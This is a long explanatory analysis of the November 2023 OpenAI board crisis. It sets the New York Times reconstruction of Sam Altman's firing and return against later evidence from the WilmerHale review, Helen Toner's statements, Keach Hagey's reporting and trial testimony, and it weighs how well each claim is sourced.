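# The New York Times reconstruction of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis, compared with later evidence

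## OpenAI's board and what the public knew in early December 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. On 9 December the New York Times published a reconstruction of these events, *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz, Mike Isaac and Karen Weise ("the article"). The article drew on interviews with more than 25 people. Several participants have since testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over the company's shift toward profit-making, so readers can now check much of what the article reported.

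The episode is hard to understand without knowing that OpenAI's unusual governance structure let a handful of people with no financial stake in the company fire its chief executive.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that surpasses humans in most respects, to benefit everyone. *CEO of the Year 2023*, Time magazine's profile of Altman, reports that donors pledged $1 billion but had given only $130 million by 2019 (Bajekal and Perrigo, 2023). The researchers needed vast amounts of computing power. Altman hoped at first that the US government would pay for it, but he did not get the funding.

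In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Microsoft soon invested $1 billion, and by 2023 its commitment had grown to $13 billion.

None of that money came with a seat on the board. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit business in which Microsoft held a minority economic interest. The nonprofit board therefore controlled both companies, and its duty was to the mission. It also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and it answered only to itself, as the Economist pointed out in *Non-profit motives*. Altman used to offer this as a reassurance. "The board can fire me.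 I think that's important," he told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023.

How much the legal control was worth in practice is another matter. Fortune (2023) relayed the view of the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the $13 billion had in effect given Microsoft "implicit control" of OpenAI, whatever the documents provided. (The structure changed in October 2025: the for-profit is now a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI explains in *Built to benefit everyone*.)

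### Six directors, four votes

In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors had jobs elsewhere and no equity in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and a scientist at the RAND Corporation. Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner had joined the board in autumn 2021, around the time that Holden Karnofsky left it because his wife was helping to start a rival company, Anthropic. Loeber infers in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky picked Toner as his successor.

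Newsday listed three directors who left OpenAI's board during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, who had co-founded another AI company; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who ran briefly for president. The remaining directors argued over replacements and appointed none.

Those departures changed the arithmetic. On a board of nine, a majority is five. Sutskever and the three independent directors would have been one short, and would have had to bring in Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. On a board of six, a majority is four. Altman and Brockman were hardly going to vote for their own removal, which left exactly four possible votes, and all four were necessary. The independent directors could do nothing without Sutskever, and Sutskever could do nothing if even one of them balked. (Sutskever later testified that he had waited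 for a board with a favourable balance.)

OpenAI's bylaws allowed four of its six directors to remove a director without holding a meeting. OpenAI adopted the bylaws in January 2016 and filed them with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the bylaws, each director is also a "member" of the corporation, a role a bit like that of a shareholder in an ordinary company. Only the members can elect or remove a director, and they need no cause. They can act "without a meeting, without prior notice, and without a vote" if enough of them sign a written consent. The number required is the number that would carry the motion at a meeting with every member present and voting, which is four when there are six members.

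The directors had no such shortcut when acting as a board. Their written decisions had to be unanimous, and a special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director. Since dismissing the chief executive was a board decision, the ordinary route would have given Altman two days' warning. But four directors could first sign as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. Those four would then be the whole board and could immediately dismiss Altman as chief executive by a unanimous written decision. This sequence is inferred from the rules. OpenAI's announcement of the firing did not describe the procedure, but it listed a board of four, which is consistent with this reading.

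The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, and nine were serving in 2023, so OpenAI must have amended them. The majority rule seems to have stayed in place. The Economist described it as current in November 2023, and David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in 2026, gave the same threshold for the period before October 2025. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an account of Schizer's analysis by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, says that firing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors.

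### What happened in public, 17 to 22 November

- Friday 17 November: OpenAI (2023), in *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, makes the firing public. The board has concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chairmanship and quits the company that night.
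- Sunday 19 November: after a weekend of talks about Altman's return, the board instead names a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offers Altman and Brockman a new home, announcing that they will start an AI unit there. Microsoft makes it known that other OpenAI staff would be welcome too. Sutskever posts on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." By the end of the day nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees have signed a letter (the employee letter) warning that they may leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs it as well.
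- Late on Tuesday 21 November, by then Wednesday on the US east coast: the two sides announce a settlement. Altman returns as chief executive, though neither he nor Brockman gets back a seat on the board. D'Angelo stays on. The two new directors are Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who takes the chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The new board is to supervise an inquiry into Altman's conduct and into the decision to fire him.

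The employee letter must have been, to some extent, a judgment on the board by the people who knew Altman best, but employees also had money at stake. Bajekal and Perrigo reported that employees had been about to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of $86 billion, that some stood to make millions by December, and that they feared the firing would stop the sale. The Washington Post found people on social media and on Blind, an anonymous forum that checks work email addresses, who identified themselves as OpenAI employees and described intense peer pressure to sign. Slashdot excerpted the Post's report at length in *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*. These reports don't show that the signatures were insincere, but they make the letter weak evidence on whether the directors had good grounds for firing Altman.

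### The explanations in circulation before the article

The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour but would not give an example. People close to them told Time that legal and confidentiality concerns kept them from doing so. Even Shear, whom the board had just hired, threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Ron Conway, an investor and mentor whom Altman called soon after the firing, told Time that the board had acted over "nitpicky, unfireable, not even close to fireable offenses".

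The press first attributed the firing to a dispute over safety. On 18 November De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, described a chief executive who wanted OpenAI to be the premier business in AI and employees who saw this as a betrayal of its mission. A Times story of the same day, which Deccan Herald carried as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*, also pointed to fears about the technology. But its reporters had seen evidence against this explanation in a message telling staff that the firing was unrelated to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practice". The board also said that it had no dispute with Altman over the safety of OpenAI's products, commercialisation or the pace of research.

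Those denials leave open the possibility that safety concerns played a part. A director could have no objection to any particular product and still think it dangerous for a company that expects to build AGI to be led by someone whose word the board cannot rely on. Two people familiar with the deliberations stressed to Time how high the directors thought the stakes were. On this account, the dispute was about candour, which mattered so much to the directors because of their concern for safety.

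On 22 November, Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Two anonymous people told Reuters that the letter and the algorithm were key developments before the firing. Other outlets repeated the story, including Fortune, where Hetzner (2023) wrote that the breakthrough may have contributed to Altman's removal, but these reports all relied on the same two people. They described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances behind the firing, which also included concern about selling new advances before understanding the consequences. OODA Loop kept this qualification in its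 summary.

*Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), published by the Times on 21 November, reported that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year and that ChatGPT's success had made things worse. It also reported that the directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats, that Altman had tried to push out Toner over a research paper she had co-written, which he thought critical of OpenAI, and that Sutskever thought Altman was not always honest with the board. The software developer Simon Willison called it the first reporting he had seen with even "a glimmer of an explanation", and he highlighted its account of an earlier revolt. In 2021 a senior scientist and other researchers had tried to get the board to remove Altman, failed, and left, and the scientist went on to form Anthropic.

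Time's profile, which appeared on 6 December, went further into the question of honesty. Bajekal and Perrigo had spoken to more than 20 people in Altman's circle. Many described him as affable, brilliant and driven, and four who had worked with him said he could be slippery and at times misleading. Two people familiar with the board's discussions said he played people off against one another and tried to make information flow through him, making it hard to know where anyone else stood. For example, they said, after Toner's paper came out in October, Altman falsely told one director that another wanted Toner off the board immediately. They said this incident did not cause the firing but was one of several that convinced Sutskever and the independent directors that they could not supervise a chief executive they did not trust. The directors then moved quickly because they expected Altman to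 rally support against them as soon as he suspected anything.

On 8 December, BNN Bloomberg (2023) similarly reported that Altman had misrepresented directors' views to one another in the Toner affair, and it also gave his reason for objecting to the paper. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, and Altman worried that regulators would read criticism from a director as a sign of deeper trouble. That is a reasonable worry for a chief executive and answers the complaint that he resented criticism, but it doesn't address the complaint that he told one director something untrue about another. Toner had by then begun to speak publicly. On 7 December, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported her claim that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

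The Washington Post's report, also of 8 December, began its account with OpenAI's senior leaders rather than its board. That autumn, a few of them had complained to the board about Altman, saying among other things that he was psychologically abusive and pitted employees against each other. Several employees said they feared retaliation. The complaints set off a review of his conduct and were "a major factor" in the firing, according to two people familiar with the board's thinking. The Post noted that the directors did not call his conduct abusive. They had already been debating whether they could hold Altman to account, and the complaints resembled their own experience of him.

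Time's article came out the day after the Post's story. The two accounts support each other, but perhaps less than they appear to, because each relies on two unnamed people who knew the board's side, and a reader in December 2023 could not tell whether they were the same two. OpenAI offered little to counter either account. A spokesperson told Time that the company could not discuss the firing until the independent review was complete, and that it continued "to stand behind Sam".

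## What the New York Times article reported and how it was sourced

The article had more sources than earlier accounts. Mickle, Metz and colleagues (2023) drew on more than 25 people with knowledge of the events, whereas Time and the Washington Post had each relied on two unnamed people for the board's side of the story. They gave no breakdown of these sources, but the article includes details that few people could have known, which suggests that both camps talked. The reporters quote a text message that Ron Conway sent to Altman and describe a phone call that woke D'Angelo at 4:30 one morning.

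A reader can't tell from the figure of 25 how many people were the source for any one claim. The reporters gave a separate count for some claims, usually two or three people. They gave none for others, including the vote to fire Altman, so the reader has to trust the reporters' judgment.

Interviews like these can establish fairly well that a meeting took place and roughly what people said there, because a reporter can check participants' accounts against each other. They are much less reliable for a phone call between two people, because everyone else who knows about it heard of it, directly or indirectly, from one of the two. Three people who all got the story from the same director amount to one source, and a reader can't tell when this has happened. Motives are even harder to establish, because people who have just been through a public fight may sincerely misremember why they started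 it. Interviews also miss whatever nobody mentions, and the article contains nothing about Murati's part in the firing or about the Sutskever memo, a 52-page document on Altman's conduct that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors.

### Seats, chips and a promotion

Mickle and colleagues wrote that the directors had clashed with Altman over who should fill the board's three empty seats. They cited no source for this, but The New York Times had reported on 21 November, citing two people familiar with the deliberations, that the directors had vetted four candidates for one seat and could not agree on any of them. Three new directors friendly to Altman would have formed a majority of five out of nine with him and Brockman, which helps explain the deadlock.

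The complaint about the chip project is better sourced but narrower. Altman met investors in the Middle East in September to discuss making AI chips, and three people said the board was concerned that he wasn't sharing all his plans. This is a much weaker claim than saying he hid the project or lied about it when asked. The article does not include a response from Altman to this concern.

Sutskever had come to fear that AI could wipe out humanity. He also believed, according to two people, that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to OpenAI's executives. In October, Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. Two people said he told several directors he might quit, and that they understood this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman.

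Sutskever's lawyer called it "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit. Sutskever may still have told colleagues that he might leave, without intending it as a threat. The reporters described the ultimatum as the directors' interpretation, so the two versions could both be accurate if the directors misread him.

It is less clear when Sutskever turned against Altman. The article reports that he and the independent directors were "whispering" behind Altman's back for months. But the Times reported on 21 November that Sutskever was among the senior leaders who discussed whether Toner should leave the board, and that shortly afterwards he "did the unexpected" and sided with the directors against Altman. The Times reporters did not reconcile their two accounts. Sutskever may have been hiding his position in those discussions, or "months" may be an overstatement. A source for Bloomberg's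 *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) said only that directors had begun talking about removing Altman "earlier in the fall".

### Toner's paper and the McCauley calls

"Decoding Intentions", the paper that caused the October quarrel, came out of CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown, which describes it as a study of how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible. Most of it is not about OpenAI. Its central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action whose sender will lose something if they fail to follow through. For instance, a government might publicly commit to testing its AI models, so that backing out would damage its reputation. The paper's three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models.

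OpenAI comes up in the third. Toner and her co-authors compared the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 to Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude. They argued that Anthropic's commitment to safety was more believable because it had given up revenue by waiting. They also credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". That phrase can be read as criticism of companies rushing to catch up with ChatGPT rather than of OpenAI itself. Even so, Toner was an OpenAI director, and the comparison she co-wrote favored a rival.

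Altman called Toner and told her the paper "could cause problems" because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board, and Altman accepted the offer. He later emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her, adding that he did not feel the two of them were "on the same page on the damage of all this". The email is the firmest evidence in this part of the story, because the Times had seen it and quoted it in an earlier article on 21 November. That article also quoted Altman's reason, that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

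Most companies would probably agree with Altman about that, but OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. It was their job to supervise him, so it was not his place to reprimand a director.

The article's most serious allegation is that Altman then called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The reporters attributed this to "people with knowledge of the conversations" but did not say how many. When directors asked McCauley about it, she said it was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", and that the company looked forward to an independent review.

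The spokeswoman did not say what Altman's recollection was. Bloomberg received the same reply to a more specific version, in which Altman quoted McCauley as saying "Helen's obviously got to go". Bloomberg's sources also said that Altman, while negotiating his return, offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. If he did, he conceded much of the complaint, though people offer apologies in negotiations for many reasons.

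The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises Altman's side as it appeared in the New Yorker. He reportedly admitted to having been "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and regarded the episode as a normal, healthy boardroom debate. It's possible that McCauley said something mildly critical of the paper, and that Altman took this as agreement and overstated it when he passed it on. That would explain her denial and his different memory. It's also possible that he made it up, and interviews with people who weren't on the phone can't establish which happened.

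Toner's seat, like the empty ones, affected who could control the board. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the six filled seats, one short of a majority. Without Toner, they would have held three of five, which was a majority if Sutskever voted with Altman. This gives Altman a possible motive for wanting Toner gone, besides the one in his email, but it isn't evidence that he acted on it.

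The Times article places the calls just before the sentence "Last month, they decided to act", which makes the calls look like the trigger for the firing. But Time's sources denied that the episode had caused the firing. According to Bloomberg, the directors had worried that a public apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason, when they thought there were deeper problems.

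### From the vote to the settlement

The four directors voted in secret, one by one, in a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of 16 November. OpenAI's outside lawyer advised them to limit what they said publicly.

Around noon the next day Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, joined a video call he thought was with Sutskever alone. He found all four directors there. After they told him he was fired, he asked, "How can I help?" They urged him to support an interim chief executive, and he said he would.

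The directors had no explanation ready for the people whose support they needed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called Murati, who couldn't tell him why Altman had been fired (three people described this call). He then phoned D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said "No" and otherwise spoke in generalities. This may well have been an honest answer, since a pattern of small deceptions isn't what most people mean by nefarious. But it gave Microsoft no reason to accept the decision, and by the next day Nadella was confident that there had been no malfeasance and was backing Altman.

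That afternoon the directors joined a call with about 15 OpenAI executives crowded into a conference room. The directors said Altman had lied to them, a stronger charge than "not consistently candid", but cited legal reasons for refusing to give details. One employee shouted that it was a coup. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties: "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner answered, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

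The reporters attributed Kwon's words to two people with knowledge of the meeting. The 21 November story had cited three people who were on the call and paraphrased Toner's reply with more context. In that version, she said that the mission was to create AI that benefits all of humanity, and that the destruction of the company could be consistent with that. The employee letter used "would" instead of "could". Toner almost certainly made a remark of this kind, but the exact wording is less certain than the quotation marks suggest. With "could", she was stating a principle that follows from OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, whereas with "would" she sounds indifferent to whether the company survived. Either version was a very bad reply to give a room of frightened executives. But according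 to the earlier story, the board thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman, which does not suggest that it wanted the company destroyed.

The executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned that night. The board did not resign. Just before 8 a.m. on 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman, who was back in San Francisco, and asked him to help stabilise the company. Altman told Time that they had asked him to come back, while people close to the board told the magazine that the call was about stability. More than two dozen supporters came to his house that day, set up laptops in the kitchen and lobbied for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. Meanwhile, Nadella suggested that Altman could come to Microsoft.

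The board was now willing to discuss Altman's return but wanted new directors who could control him. It encouraged the choice of Bret Taylor, the former chairman of Twitter, who quickly won everyone's approval and helped the two sides negotiate. Without this detail, a reader might assume that Taylor, who became chairman when Altman returned, was Altman's candidate.

The two sides found it harder to agree on the rest of the board. On 19 November Altman's camp set another deadline, saying everyone would leave unless the directors resigned by 10 a.m. Altman went to the office to be there when the company announced his return, while the three independent directors spent the day in meetings from their homes. Altman's side proposed several new directors, including Penny Pritzker, a commerce secretary under President Obama, and Diane Greene, the founder of the software company VMware. The two sides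 couldn't settle on names, and they also argued over whether Altman should get his board seat back and whether a law firm should review his leadership. That evening the directors told Murati that they were appointing Emmett Shear. "I'm going to Microsoft," Altman told friends as he left. About a dozen people came to a staff meeting Shear called that night, including Sutskever. Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with Sutskever in tears to change his mind, and he stood stone-faced, but by morning he had signed the employee letter.

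At 4:30 that morning, an employee woke D'Angelo with a call and told him that the company would collapse unless he resigned within half an hour. He hung up. But more than 700 people had signed the letter, and the directors had little choice except to negotiate. On 21 November D'Angelo suggested Larry Summers to Altman as a board member, and Altman liked the idea. The two men and Nadella then questioned Summers about his views on AI and management. The New York Times reported that his addition pushed Altman to give up his demand for a board seat and accept an investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bloomberg reported that the departing directors had pushed for this, partly because they wanted someone there who would remember what had happened.

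### Fear against profit

Mickle and colleagues described the firing as the culmination of years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and others who saw the technology as a "once-in-a-lifetime profit and prestige ...". They wrote that the outcome showed that "Silicon Valley's tech elite and deep-pocketed corporate interests" have the upper hand in AI's development.

There is some evidence for the first part. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking said some directors saw ChatGPT's success as antithetical to creating safe AI. Sutskever's fears were real, and the 21 November story mentioned directors who thought Altman was too focused on expansion. But the specific grievances concern what Altman told the directors and who would sit on the board. None concerns a product the directors wanted to stop or a safety measure he refused. The article begins with the directors' reason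 for firing him, which was that they believed he had been dishonest.

Critics made this objection in December 2023, and it is strong because it relies only on the article's own reporting. Robison reported that Toner had also said publicly, two days before the article came out, that the issue was trust and not AI safety. McCauley testified similarly in 2026, listing resistance to oversight, lies and the concerns of senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial.

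The two camps don't fit the people very well either. The reporters wrote that the independent directors "were united by a concern that A.I. could become more intelligent than humans". Altman shared that concern, at least in public. In May 2023 he had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also wasn't an obvious representative of the profit motive, since the reporters wrote that he owned only a tiny stake in OpenAI. Paul Graham, his mentor, told them that one explanation for why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer was that "he likes power". The reported grievances fit a struggle over power better than one over profit, although profit surely mattered to the investors and employees who helped Altman win.

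Another objection, made by one critic at the time, was that the article gives two incompatible accounts of Altman's part in the revolt. Near the top, he changes his mind "within hours" and declares war on the board. Further down, he is as puzzled as everyone else and thinks about founding a new company, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, has to tell him to "be willing to fight back at least a little more". The timing, at least, can be reconciled. Chesky and Altman spoke on the day of the firing, so Altman could have been reluctant in the afternoon and ready to fight by night. But the reporters left unclear who took the initiative, and they described nothing Altman did on 17 November that would count as a declaration of war.

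The same critic also concluded that Altman had been fighting from the start and that his allies had persuaded the reporters to portray him as reluctant. This is conjecture. Friends of Altman who talked to the Times would have had an interest in making him look reluctant, but he may really have hesitated, as people who have just lost their jobs often do.

Treating Altman's promise to help as a proven lie was also conjecture. The reporters wrote that he "changed his mind", and someone who breaks a promise didn't necessarily lie when making it. Moreover, he had promised to support an interim chief executive, and the first one, Murati, was at his house by the next day, working for his return.

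The article gives plenty of evidence that money was powerful. Microsoft's offer gave the employees somewhere to go, which made their threat to leave much stronger. Three of the four directors who fired Altman lost their seats. But the settlement was less one-sided than the claim that money won implies. Altman gave up his own seat and accepted an investigation that he had resisted. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, stayed on the board and had proposed one of the two new directors, and the old board had encouraged the choice of the other. Critics took this as a hopeful sign that the new board would stand up to Altman, but on 9 December 2023 the new directors, Taylor and Summers, had served for less than three weeks, and it was too early to know.

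## What former directors, OpenAI's review and later reporters added

Altman had accepted an investigation of the firing as part of the settlement. On 8 December 2023, the day before the article came out, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. They chaired a special committee of OpenAI's new board, and the committee announced the outcome the following March. Two of the directors who had lost their seats later gave some of the examples they had withheld in November, and several reporters spent far longer on the story than the Times had been able to. Nobody spoke under oath, and most of those who spoke had something to gain from being believed.

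### A loss of trust, and no written report

OpenAI's summary is the only official public account of the review. According to that summary, WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the old directors, the old board's advisers and OpenAI executives. They concluded that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. They also found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

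The lawyers also faulted the directors for hurrying, giving key stakeholders no notice, making no full inquiry and offering Altman no chance to respond. The directors had expected his removal to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. This fits well with the article's account, in which Nadella makes calls to find out why Altman was removed and a room full of executives can't get an explanation.

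The most quoted finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", is much weaker than an exoneration. Very little that a chief executive does *obliges* a board to dismiss him, and the lawyers found in the same sentence that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". People can accept both findings whether they think the firing was justified or a terrible mistake.

Another finding needs the same care. The lawyers concluded that the announcement of 17 November, with its phrase about Altman not being "consistently candid", had accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. So the directors really did fire him for the reason they gave. Whether they were right about him is a separate matter, and the summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled anyone. (Taylor was a little warmer toward the old board when he spoke to reporters. OODA Loop (2024) quoted him as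 saying that it had "acted in good faith", words that do not appear in the written summary.)

The review supports the directors' stated reason and counts against the article's larger theme of a conflict between fear and profit. It doesn't rule out that the directors lost trust in Altman over what he had told the board about safety, which turned out to be one of Toner's complaints.

 On the chip project and the McCauley calls, the summary is silent.

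After the review, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. Giving up that seat had been his biggest concession in November, and it lasted less than four months. Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, which appears in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

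OODA Loop noted at the time that OpenAI had not published the lawyers' report. It now seems that no written report existed. Ronan Farrow investigated Altman for the New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. In The Verge's April 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he said they had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. Many legal experts he spoke to found the lack of a written report extraordinary, and many people at OpenAI found it shocking.

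A company can defend keeping such findings oral, since a written report can leak or end up in a lawsuit. Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI went public, shareholders could use Delaware law to demand the underlying documents. But without a report, outsiders have to rely on a summary released by the committee that recommended keeping Altman.

It is also unclear who received the briefings. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this a lie. Farrow thought it was untrue but acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. OpenAI's summary doesn't resolve the dispute. In it, OpenAI attributes "knowledge of the review's findings" to the special committee and describes the full board as acting on the committee's recommendation.

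Farrow also described the committee's two members as directors whom Altman had "helped install". That is true only in a limited sense, because the old board helped choose both.

### Toner gives examples

On 28 May 2024, six months after the firing, Toner finally gave specifics in an interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright.

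Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so Altman may not have thought the board needed to approve it or even hear about it. Still, her claim is specific enough that anyone on the board at the time could contradict it. It also changes how one reads the article, which reported that some directors saw ChatGPT's success as antithetical to building safe AI. Toner's complaint was that nobody had told the directors about the product. That is an objection to how Altman treated the board, and it would apply even if ChatGPT were perfectly safe.

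Toner's next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said Altman owned the fund and had not told the directors, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. According to later reporting, he explained that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. If so, he may never have stood to profit. But the tax reasons don't explain why he didn't tell the directors, who relied on him to disclose such arrangements so that they could judge for themselves. The article did not mention the fund.

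According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), she also said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which left the directors unable to tell how well those processes were working. She said executives had told the board in the autumn of 2023 that they could not trust Altman. She was speaking on the record, whereas the Washington Post had relied on unnamed sources when it reported this in December.

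According to Fortune, Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident. This helps explain the directors' silence in November 2023, since any single example would have looked too small to justify firing the head of such a prominent AI company. Her argument is also hard to test, because a habitual deceiver and a busy, careless executive who was telling the truth would both be expected to give a long run of innocuous explanations.

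Taylor replied that WilmerHale had ruled out some causes of the firing and that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Neither point addresses whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT or the fund.

The two sides had a longer exchange in the Economist that week. Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they argued that later events, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, were a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. They also wrote of a "toxic culture of lying", a phrase The Decoder highlighted.

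Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept these claims about events at OpenAI and pointed to the WilmerHale review, but they agreed with the former directors that AI needs effective regulation. They also called Altman "highly forthcoming" (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024).

Taylor and Summers were describing first-hand the six months they had worked with Altman, immediately after he had lost his job over a lack of candour. He had good reason to be careful then, and they could not have seen how he treated the previous board. Toner and McCauley had seen it, but they had also lost their seats over the decision they were defending. The statements are most useful where they are specific enough for someone else to check.

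### Three features and a test in India

In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey supplied more checkable detail in a book about Altman and an excerpt published in the Journal, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders.

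One episode lends some support to Toner's complaint about safety processes. In late 2022 OpenAI was preparing enhancements to GPT-4, its next large model. They needed approval from the deployment safety board, a panel that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review risky models before release. Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three enhancements. Toner found that it had approved only one, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the excerpt, also reports.

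This is better evidence than anything the article reports about phone calls, because a panel's approvals should leave records. The records can't show why Altman got it wrong. He might have confused features staff had submitted with features the panel had approved. But a director who had caught one such error would have good reason to stop taking his word on safety reviews.

In the second episode, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Windows Central reports that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had been at the meeting, and the directors had not learned of the test there.

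Accounts differ on how much blame Altman deserves for this. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. In Windows Central's version, Microsoft was responsible for the launch, so Altman would be at fault only for failing to report it, and only if he knew about it by the time of the meeting.

Both episodes help reconcile the safety fears described in the article with WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the firing. Although the directors were not trying to stop GPT-4, they were supposed to be able to stop any dangerous model, and they could hardly do that without knowing which safety reviews had taken place.

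The article reported that Altman had told "other directors" that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, identifies Sutskever as the person Altman told. Sutskever would know what Altman had said to him, and McCauley would know what she had said to Altman, so together they could establish whether the message was accurate. Even if it wasn't, Altman could still have sincerely misunderstood McCauley.

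The other claim concerned Sutskever's anger over the promotion of another researcher, Jakub Pachocki. Hagey reported that Altman had promised both men they could direct OpenAI's research, that the company lost months of work to the confusion, and that Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman around then. If Altman did promise both men the same job, they had a legitimate grievance against him, though Sutskever's anger may also have been partly wounded pride, as the Times article made it sound.

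Hagey also offered an explanation for the directors' silence: much of their information had come from Murati, and they wanted to protect her.

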